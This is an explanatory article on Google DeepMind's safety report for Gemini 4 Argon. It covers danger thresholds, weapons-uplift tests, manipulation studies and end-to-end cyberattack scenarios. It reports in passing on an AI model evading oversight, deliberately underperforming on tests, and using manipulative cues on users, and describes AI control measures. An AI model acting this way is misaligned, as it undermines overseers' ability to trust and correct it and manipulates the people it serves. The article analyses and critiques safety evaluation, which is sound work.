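# Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon

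## What Google published and how its danger thresholds work

Gemini 4 Argon is a large AI model built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and released in the autumn of 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, Google DeepMind tests whether it could help someone make a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether people could lose control of it. The tests follow Google's own Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability that Google considers dangerous. Google published Argon's results in a Safety & Security Report of more than ninety pages. For several of those levels, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached them.

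### A release in two stages

Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September 2026 as one for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" that would roll out soon. Google started with a select group of trusted defenders, who got access through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported the next day in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that they received the model without its guardrails on cyber work. Developers, companies and consumers had to wait until 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for all of them in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

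Google published its safety documents on that second date. The Safety & Security Report contains the test results. A much shorter model card accompanies it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index of all such cards, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind generally refers readers to the safety reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa (2026) published the third document, a blog post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, two hours after the release post. It covers Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

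Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins with an executive summary and a short part on safeguards, covering how Google trained the model, how it intervenes while the model is running, how it monitors accounts after launch, and whom it trusts with wider access. This part also has a section on "AI control", meaning measures meant to limit the damage if a model works against the people who run it. Everything from page 13 onward concerns the Frontier Safety Framework. Misuse comes first, with separate chapters on weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Each chapter presents threat models, an assessment against the threshold, tests by outsiders, and a conclusion. A chapter on the strength of the safeguards follows. The part on loss of control starts on page 63 and covers the automation of AI research, the model's capacity to escape oversight, and an "alignment assessment"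 of whether it behaves as its developers intend. That part is long and runs to at least section 3.4.5.2, from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage about training that acts on the model's written reasoning.

The report's threshold assessment for manipulation fills about eleven pages, more than those for weapons and cyberattack combined, although manipulation is the domain whose threshold Google still labels exploratory. A likely reason is that the field has no settled way to measure manipulation, so the testers had more to explain.

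### Whom the report answers to

Google has not always published such documents on time. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking its promises to the US government and international bodies. Google also did not answer direct questions about whether it had submitted that model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain. Google published Argon's model card and full report on the day of general release, which is a clear improvement, but by then the defenders had been using the model without cyber guardrails for most of two weeks.

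SB 53 is a 2025 California law on transparency from the largest AI developers, and the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate compliance framework for them. Google appears not to have done so, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, which studies AI governance. The writer welcomes this, and reads the Frontier Safety Framework as showing how Google puts some of its regulatory obligations into practice. If that reading is right, a report under the framework is also the natural place for Google to meet its duties under both the law and the code. This is an inference from how Google organises its documents, and a statement from Google that it wrote the Argon report for either purpose would be better evidence.

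Google's promise in the framework itself is narrower and doesn't include publishing a report. When Google judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities.

### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, becoming the third frontier company to adopt such a document. In version 2.0, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each threshold. That version also covered deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in the policy database AGORA. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, released in September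 2025.

Version 3.1, now titled Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed on 17 April 2026 without the press release that earlier versions had. It added a lower tier of threshold, raised the security standard for misuse, and merged the misalignment domain, which had been exploratory, with the AI research domain. The Argon report must be based on this version or one very close to it, because Google assesses the model against the lower tier, which did not exist before April. The only visible difference is that the report uses the heading "Loss of Control" for what the framework calls "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment".

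### Two tiers of threshold

Google sorts the dangers into four domains. Three concern people misusing a model for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The fourth, machine learning research and misalignment, covers the risk that AI speeds up its own development, or acts against its developers' intentions, faster than society can manage the consequences.

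In each domain, Google starts with threat models, which are descriptions of how a model could lead to disaster. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make one of them possible. That set becomes a critical capability level, or CCL. Google defines CCLs as the levels "at which, absent mitigation measures, frontier AI models or systems may pose" a "heightened risk of severe harm". A tracked capability level, or TCL, is the lower tier, where the heightened risk is of "significant but not severe levels of harm". Google DeepMind described the procedure for cyberattack in its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Its researchers studied several high-impact attacks, estimated with specialists what each step had cost the attackers, and judged how far foreseeable AI could reduce that cost.

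For weapons, there is one CCL and one TCL. A model reaches the CCL if, in Google's reference scenarios, it gives attackers with modest resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. Google measures it against a world with no generative AI, so the help people already get from older chatbots does not lower the score. The TCL concerns the same kind of help to the same attackers, but the result is a "material risk of CBRN attacks" whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, which the GovAI post criticises.

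A model reaches the cyber CCL if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when it interacts with people in certain high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. Neither domain has a TCL.

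Machine learning research has two CCLs. A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google can only observe that acceleration once it has happened. The automation level depends instead on the model's ability. A model reaches it when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

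The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is below these two. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI post calls this definition "notably vague", criticizes Google for not naming the evaluations that would determine whether a model meets it, and considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right.

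### From testing to release

Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the threat models. Testers give the model tools, supporting software and extra computing time to draw out the most it can do (called elicitation), since a determined attacker would do the same. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance, and only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

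Small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can be exempt from the assessment. Google may skip it if the responsible body inside the company finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. The early access for vetted defenders looks like this kind of release, but the dates alone do not show whether Google used the exception.

For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next round of assessment. It differs from a TCL, which marks a danger in its own right. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may respond by moving the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party record of changes to company documents, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card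 Google dates to February 2026, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack.

For research automation, Google considers its own rate of progress as well as test scores, because it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does to speed up AI research. With weapons or hacking, an outsider might put far more effort into the model than Google's testers did, so the tests have to be conservative. Considering its own progress is sensible up to a point, but it makes Google the only party with access to the main evidence.

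If the assessment shows that a model has reached a threshold, Google develops safeguards for the relevant ability and then estimates the remaining risk. At a CCL, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that can be assessed, showing that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. A TCL does not require a safety case. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the result. Google does not say who sits on that body, and the GovAI post points out that it also does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

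In its judgement on misuse, Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely people are to get past them, how widely it plans to release the model, how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse before, and what rival models offer. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google can argue that its own release adds little danger. That argument is sound for any single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Google partly concedes this when it writes that its measures protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

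Safeguards against misuse apply only to outside users, but safeguards against dangers from the model itself must also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. At the stealth TCL, Google can also accept the risk of a model that is capable of evading oversight if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make this ability dangerous.

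### Guarding the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on a sufficiently large computer and strip out the protections Google trained in. Google therefore recommends a level of security for every CCL, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For the three misuse domains it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. These may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks on staff with sensitive access, searches of the training data for signs of tampering, mock attacks in the style of sophisticated hacking groups, and a response team on duty around the clock. Before April 2026, Google recommended plain Level 2 for these domains.

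The recommended security level does not cover state actors, although Google acknowledges that well-resourced ones might be interested in a model that greatly assists cyberattack. Google argues that automated defence and social adaptation could soften the effects of a theft, so tighter security, which would hinder innovation, is probably not warranted. The recommendation rises to Level 3 for the acceleration of AI research and Level 4 for its automation, provided the whole industry adopts Level 4 together. Google is not strictly required to meet any of these levels. It may instead judge its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to comparable models. The TCLs have no recommended security level.

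### What "cannot rule out" commits Google to

Under Google's rules for accepting risk, a model counts as acceptable, with nothing further to show, if the assessment "indicates no T/CCL is reached". If the assessment indicates that the model has reached one, the duties described above apply. The rules don't cover cases where the assessment leaves doubt, as it did for Argon in several domains.

On a plain reading, a model falls under the second branch if Google is unsure whether it has crossed the threshold, because the first branch requires a finding that it hasn't. Google must then provide everything it would for a model that had certainly crossed: safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk, a safety case if the threshold is a CCL, a decision by the governance body, and either security at the recommended level or a reason why less will do. The layout of Google's report fits this reading,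 since the chapter on misuse safeguards has tests for cyberattack and weapons, the misuse domains where Google could not rule out that the model had reached a CCL.

As a claim about the model, though, "cannot rule out" is much weaker than "reached". Argon would have reached the biological CCL if it gave people of modest means enough help to add severe expected harm. Google's statement means only that its tests did not show that Argon falls short of this. Such tests can easily be inconclusive, because nobody can run a real attack to see how much the model helps, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions and simulated tasks. Poor results after serious efforts at elicitation give some grounds for reassurance, but a model that does well might be dangerous or might just be good at the substitutes.

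Under this approach, Google acts without waiting for proof of danger, and it is less likely to miss an ability that its testers failed to draw out. But readers don't learn how likely Google thinks it is that Argon has crossed a line. A team could write that it cannot rule this out whether it put the chance at one in ten or nine in ten. The wording may also affect whether Google informs the authorities, which it aims to do when it judges that a model has "reached" a CCL. Read literally, that excludes a model about which Google is unsure.

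A model reaches the stealth TCL when Google cannot rule out that it undermines human control. Saying that Google cannot rule out this TCL therefore adds a second layer of doubt. In practice the second layer adds very little, and the verdict amounts to an admission that Google would not go without extra safeguards for a model with these abilities.

### The verdicts on Argon

The framework has a single weapons threshold in each tier, but Google gave its verdicts by type of weapon.

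| Domain | Tier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | CCL | Google cannot rule it out |
| Biological weapons | TCL | Follows from the CCL: Google cannot rule out the lower level either |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | CCL | Follows from the TCL: below the critical level |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Google rules it out "with reasonable confidence" |
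| Cyberattack | CCL | Google cannot rule it out |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | No verdict found |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Google cannot rule it out |
| AI research, acceleration | CCL | No formal verdict found; Google finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" |
| AI research, automation | CCL | No formal verdict found; Google finds that "humans remain involved" |

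Google does not define the line between significant and severe harm, but that matters little for this model. Google could not rule out even the higher level in biology, and it ruled out the lower level for the other weapons, so no verdict in the weapons rows depends on exactly where the line is. A future model that falls between the two levels will be harder to classify.

Google's findings on AI research come close to settling whether the model has reached the CCLs. The acceleration CCL requires that AI progress has substantially sped up, and Google's finding almost directly contradicts this. The automation CCL requires a model that can do all the work of a research team, but Google reports only that some components of the work "are getting automated" while people stay involved.

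The manipulation threshold is the only one for which Argon's status is unclear. The chapter on misuse safeguards has no section on manipulation, perhaps because Google placed Argon below the threshold, or perhaps because the threshold is exploratory. Results for earlier Gemini models don't show whether Argon reached it.

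## Tests for help with weapons and for manipulation

Google's open verdict on biological weapons is based on two attack scenarios. In both, Google found measurable gains over what a person could get from the web and from earlier Gemini models, and Argon's information was accurate and actionable. It is unclear how large the gains were, how many testers took part, how they scored the results, and what outside testers found. Outsiders can hardly review the tests without these details. A gain that forty specialists scored blind, for example, would be much stronger evidence than one that two specialists noticed in a handful of conversations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined which details of method three developers gave in their spring 2025 reports, including Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

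Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, eleven months before Argon's report, explains how Google ran such tests at the time. Gemini 3 Pro was an earlier model, so its results can be compared with Argon's but cannot replace them.

### The attacker Google imagines

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind built its attack scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. The scenarios assume an attacker with low to medium resources, which excludes state weapons programmes. Those programmes would probably gain less from a chatbot, because they can hire specialists who have the knowledge it would provide.

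Google wants to estimate expected harm, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability. One way to write the model's contribution is

N₁p₁H − N₀p₀H

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a model raises the yearly chance of a successful one from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model then adds a hundred expected deaths a year, although an attack remains very unlikely. Anthropic, a rival developer, places biological risk from AI in the same category of "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and notes that every frontier lab's safety framework refers to it.

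Nobody can observe most of these quantities. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little history to draw on, and uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios to prioritize. The tests mostly provide evidence about p, but they also hint at N, since more people may try if a model saves them time.

### Question sets and red teams

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind shuffles the answer options and asks each question several times to reduce the effects of chance and any bias towards one position. It treats the scores as one-sided evidence, because an attacker would need this kind of knowledge but also much more. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, including a notable gain on the cloning questions. It showed no significant change on VCT,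 a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

High scores were already normal before Gemini 3 Pro. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum and clearly above human experts. VCT was an exception. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, by Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026), also found that many tasks are no longer informative. Some harder tasks still separate newer models from older ones, and recent gains are concentrated in those, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. The Argon report covers "additional static evaluations" in about a page, after Google's assessments against both thresholds, so these tests probably carried little weight in the verdict.

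Open-ended questions are a more demanding test of the model. Google DeepMind writes them to cover attackers with different resources, equipment and intentions, then checks whether the answers would help them. But it still sets all the questions in advance, including the follow-ups. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web, and they lacked the detail an attacker with limited resources would need.

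In red teaming, an expert plays the attacker and can ask about a step the model skipped or press for a better answer when one looks wrong. Google DeepMind splits each scenario into stages and provides a short summary of what a person could find out about each stage from the internet alone. The expert then tries to get something more useful from the model. This is much closer to what a determined attacker would do than a fixed list of questions, but the results are harder to compare between models because two experts may take different approaches or disagree about whether an answer was useful.

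The experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found minimal uplift for all four kinds of weapon. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time by pulling together public information. Outside testers ran their own scenarios for chemical and biological risks and similarly found that the model could save time for technically trained users, but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for people with less training.

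### Why only biology stayed open

Google DeepMind ruled out the critical level for Gemini 3 Pro because the model's answers contained little that was new and were too incomplete for an attacker to follow. It described the model's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". That argument was already getting weaker in February 2026, when Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the newer model, in a mode called Deep Think, could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". The company still ruled out the critical level because the model did not offer novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages.

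Argon's two scenarios remove much of what was left of this argument. Accurate, actionable information that is measurably better than a web baseline is uplift, but no test can directly measure whether it is enough to add severe expected harm. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind handles such cases by allowing a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests. If the evidence does not exclude the critical level, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards.

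In 2025, Google DeepMind also could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Version 3.0 of the framework later shifted the assessment from a model's abilities in isolation towards expected harm in the real world. Under the new approach, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the cloning questions. The newer assessment therefore seems easier to pass, which makes Argon's still-open biological verdict more serious than the one in 2025.

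The tests on other weapons show that accurate answers alone don't give significant uplift. Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were already generally accurate and actionable in 2025, but they added little to what was on the web. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels on a scale from minimal to catastrophic, but found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

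Physical obstacles probably explain much of the difference between biology and the rest. A nuclear weapon requires material that states guard closely and no chatbot can supply. The damage from a chemical or radiological attack depends heavily on how much material the attacker has, whereas some infectious diseases spread from person to person. Equally good advice can therefore add far more expected harm in biology.

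For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google made the stronger claim that Argon is below even the tracked level. The Argon report has about five pages on the critical level for weapons and one on the tracked level. One page is not much for a claim about three kinds of weapon, though Google may be relying on the same evidence for both levels.

### From a good answer to an attack

An attack has several stages, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose there are five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of overall success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises only to about 6%. If it raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the total rises to about 33%. How much Argon would help an attacker therefore depends heavily on whether its gains were in one stage of each scenario or in all of them, and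 "measurable gains" could mean either.

Expert testers also differ from the attackers they imitate because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They may therefore get help from a model that a novice couldn't, so the test may overstate the risk. For a safety test, that is better than understating it. Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, and a good written answer doesn't show that the reader could carry out the work.

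A trial with novices in a real laboratory avoids both problems. Panoplia Laboratories ran one, coordinated and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers randomly assigned novices either to a group that could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or to a control group that had only the internet. They then compared how the groups did at physical tasks from a biological threat scenario. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and judged that the trial and its other evidence did not show uplift that would add severe harm. Such trials provide the most direct evidence available about what novices can do with a model's help, but they are slow. By the time Google DeepMind used this one, it was assessing a newer model than the novices had worked with.

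Even a good laboratory trial covers only some of the ways people might use a model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that testers don't see when they evaluate either one alone. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which Google discusses in a short section of the Argon report's weapons chapter. The tests also cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack, or how likely the authorities are to stop them.

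These gaps matter more for Google's verdict on the other weapons than for its verdict on biological ones. Google needs only credible evidence of uplift to say that it cannot rule out the biological level, and two scenarios in which the model helped more than the web are enough. But to rule out the tracked level for the other weapons, it has to be confident that its testers covered the important scenarios and found the most the model could do. Outsiders can't share that confidence without knowing how many testers there were and how long they spent.

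### Measuring manipulation in people

Researchers can test manipulation more directly than help with weapons, because people can change their minds during a study. Google DeepMind distinguishes the harm of the process, in which manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, from harmful outcomes such as financial loss or damage to democracy. Its framework focuses on outcomes.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online platform. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade them of a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques, which were optional. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated the strength and direction of their opinion on a numerical scale before and afterwards. To measure behaviour, the researchers looked at whether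 people were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

Google DeepMind then compared the groups using an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the chatbot group's odds divided by the flashcard group's. For belief change, the highest ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.6, and Google DeepMind reported the same figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. At that ratio, if 20% of flashcard readers change their minds (odds of 0.25), about 47% of the chatbot group change theirs (odds of 0.9). If only 5% of flashcard readers do, about 16% of the chatbot group do.

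The Gemini 3 Pro study found that the chatbots did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. It found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near the alert threshold.

The comparison between the two models is weaker than it sounds. The 421 people in the chatbot group appear to include users of both. If the researchers divided them evenly, about 210 people talked with each model. For an outcome that half of them showed, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the models would then run from about 0.67 to 1.5 times the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a 25% increase in the odds.

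A separate, automated test measured how often the models try to manipulate. A chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and Gemini discussed the decision with it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, but its study of effectiveness could have missed a moderate improvement, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the increase.

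The study design, sample sizes, effects and verdict for Argon remain unclear. Google gives manipulation about fourteen pages in the Argon report, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, but the extra length doesn't indicate what the results were.

### Persuasion outside the study

Flashcards are a weak comparison because, unlike a chatbot, they can't answer a person's objections. Some of the 3.6 may therefore come from the conversational format or from honest arguments rather than from manipulation. Google DeepMind could have separated these effects by adding a group that talked with a human persuader, or with a chatbot told to argue honestly. The figure is also the highest of several measures, so chance may have inflated it.

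The study's low stakes also limit its conclusions. The critical level concerns high-stakes situations, but changing a rating or signing a petition has little consequence for a participant. People might resist more if their savings or health were at stake. Researchers cannot ethically test this by talking volunteers into serious harm. An ethics committee that included outside academics reviewed this study. The ratings before and after the conversation also don't show whether people still held their new opinion a month later.

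In other ways, the study may understate the danger. A real manipulator could stay in touch with someone for months and learn what that person fears. A campaign could also reach far more people than any study, and an odds ratio from 610 volunteers doesn't account for that reach. If a campaign reached ten million people and changed the minds of one in a hundred, it would sway 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election.

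Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Using their own classifier, they found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This result helps in judging how readily the model produces harmful material for malicious users, but it is less useful for judging how persuasive the model is, since a persuasive message need not look harmful.

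Google DeepMind's section on manipulation does not give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert. An odds ratio of 3.6 was too low, but readers can't tell whether the threshold is 5 or 50. Even with Argon's effect sizes, they would also need the threshold to judge how close that model came.

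## Tests of cyberattack ability

Google's main result on cyberattack ability, reported by Dragan and Popa, is that Argon solved all 12 end-to-end attack scenarios in the company's test. The previous generation of Gemini solved five. After a perfect score, Google had little basis for placing Argon below the critical level, and it concluded that it could not rule that level out. How much the score means for real organisations depends on what the scenarios required, how many tries Argon had, and how much Google's choice of tasks affected the result.

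### The cost of an attack

Google DeepMind judges cyber risk by how far a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack. If an attacker spends C on each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success costs C/p on average. An attacker who spends $100,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in five pays an average of $500,000 per success. If a model halves the spending per attempt and doubles the success rate, the average cost per success falls to $125,000. More attackers can then afford to attack, and each can attack more often.

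The saving depends on which steps the model can do. Suppose $60,000 of the $100,000 goes on finding a flaw that the target's owners don't know about, and the rest on four easier steps. A model that does those four steps for free saves the gang only 40%, because the gang still has to pay a specialist to find the flaw. A test of a single skill can miss this. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticised existing evaluations as ad hoc, with no systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. They proposed examining the whole chain, partly to find gaps in the tests and partly to help defenders decide what to protect first. Popa also co-wrote Google's post on Argon's safety.

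To test cyberattack ability, Google DeepMind (2025) adapted established security frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. An attack chain starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns about the target, and ends with "action on objectives", such as stealing data or shutting down machines.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state in their threat models which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attacker is. Attackers range from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced teams that can stay inside a network for months. Threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or data breaches that do great economic damage. The kind of attacker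 matters a lot for a model like Argon, because an expert team could already carry out most of the steps and would mainly gain speed, while a novice could become able to carry out an entire attack that was previously out of reach.

### What a scenario asks of the model

In an end-to-end test, the model usually gets a goal and some access to an isolated network that the testers have built, often called a cyber range. It has to identify the machines on the network and their software, find a weakness in one machine, and write or adapt code to exploit it. Once it has initial access to that machine, it typically has to steal passwords or gain wider permissions, move to other machines, and reach the goal, which might be a protected file or control of a server.

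Capture-the-flag challenges are a simpler format, in which the model finds and exploits a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. An end-to-end scenario is harder mainly because, as with a weapons attack, the model has to succeed at every stage. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it gets through all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice a mistake and try something else.

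Even a realistic test network can have no one defending it. In a real company, security staff may notice an intruder and disconnect the machine, so an attack that is easy to detect may fail in practice even if it succeeds in a test. It is unclear whether anyone defended the networks in Google's 12 scenarios.

### Attempts, tools and time

It is also unclear how many attempts Argon had at each scenario, what tools and computing budget the testers gave it, and how long the same work would take a human specialist. The cyber chapter of Google's Argon report has its own section on elicitation, in addition to the general one, which suggests that the testers prepared the model specifically for cyber tasks.

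The number of attempts allowed at each scenario can greatly change what the score means. Suppose Argon had a 30% chance of solving any given scenario on a single try. With one try at each, it would have a 0.3¹² chance of solving all 12, or about one in two million. If it had ten tries at each and needed only one success, its chance per scenario would rise to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and its chance of solving all 12 to about 71%. Counting the best of several tries is reasonable in a safety test because real attackers can also try again. But on a well-defended network, nine failed attacks would probably set off alarms before the tenth.

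The budget and the time a human would need matter because the threat models are about cost. Argon can write up to 1 million tokens (small chunks of text) in one response. The previous limit was 64,000, according to Zorz. At the introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, an attempt that used ten million output tokens would cost $100, plus the charge for input. A specialist who charges $100 an hour would cost the same if the scenario took an hour, and $4,000 if it took a 40-hour week. Argon would get the same perfect score in both cases, but an attacker would save a lot of money only in the second.

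The testers also needed a model that would comply with hacking requests, because one that refuses can fail a scenario it is able to solve. The version without cyber guardrails, which Zorz reported Google was also giving to its internal teams, would be the natural one to test, but it's unclear whether the testers used it.

Weak elicitation usually makes a dangerous model look safe, but it can't have lowered Argon's score here, because Argon solved all 12 scenarios. For the same reason, Argon can't have deliberately failed any of them, a possibility that Google discusses for its weapons tests. The comparison with the previous generation is less certain. If Google improved the tools or allowed more attempts between the two tests, part of the rise from five to 12 came from those changes rather than from the model.

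### How much 12 successes can prove

A model can get a perfect score without being perfect. Suppose the 12 scenarios were independent samples from a large population of similar attacks, and Argon had the same probability p of solving each one. Its chance of solving all 12 would be p¹². The 95% one-sided lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If Argon's true success rate were below about 78%, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty.

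Under the same assumptions, the gain over the previous generation is hard to attribute to luck. Argon solved every scenario that the earlier model solved, plus seven more. If the two models were equally good, each of those seven would have been as likely to be solved by only the earlier model as by only Argon. The chance that Argon would be the one to solve all seven is then 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

The scenarios aren't a random sample of possible cyberattacks. Nobody has a complete list to sample from, and a company that builds its tests around threat models picks scenarios for their relevance to severe harm. So the 78% doesn't estimate how often Argon would succeed against a randomly chosen hospital or bank. That rate could be higher if Google chose unusually hard attacks, or much lower if real networks are better defended than the test networks.

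The scenarios probably aren't independent either. If they share software, network layouts or designers, a model may be able to solve several of them with one technique. If the 12 scenarios contain only as much information as four independent ones, the lower bound drops to 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%.

Repeated attempts weaken the bound further, because it then applies to success within the allowed number of tries. With ten tries per scenario, a model with about a 14% chance of success on each try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who gets only one try, the relevant figure is 14%.

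### A test that Argon has outgrown

Google can no longer measure progress by counting how many of the 12 scenarios a model solves. Under the same simple assumptions, a model that solves such scenarios 90% of the time has a 28% chance of solving all 12, and one that solves them 99% of the time has an 89% chance. The two will often get the same score, although the weaker one fails ten times as often. The count also doesn't distinguish a model that finishes in an hour from one that needs a day.

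This is already a practical problem, because Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that can at best tie with Argon on these scenarios. Google DeepMind reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a public benchmark on exploiting software flaws, compared with 42.0% for Argon. A count of solved scenarios could not have shown this considerable gain in a relevant skill.

Google had a warning before its test became too easy to measure further gains, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattack. Argon's inconclusive result came about eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card, so the alert seems to have worked as intended. Google will need harder scenarios for later models, perhaps with defenders who respond to the attack, or a finer measure such as the cost of each success.

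A perfect score doesn't prove that Argon has reached the critical level, because the expected harm also depends on how many people would use the model for cyberattacks and how well their targets defend themselves.

### A flaw in hospital software

Google also offered evidence from outside the test range. Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, uses Argon in a program called Scan for Good, which looks for serious weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. According to Zorz, Google said the model found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched the flaw.

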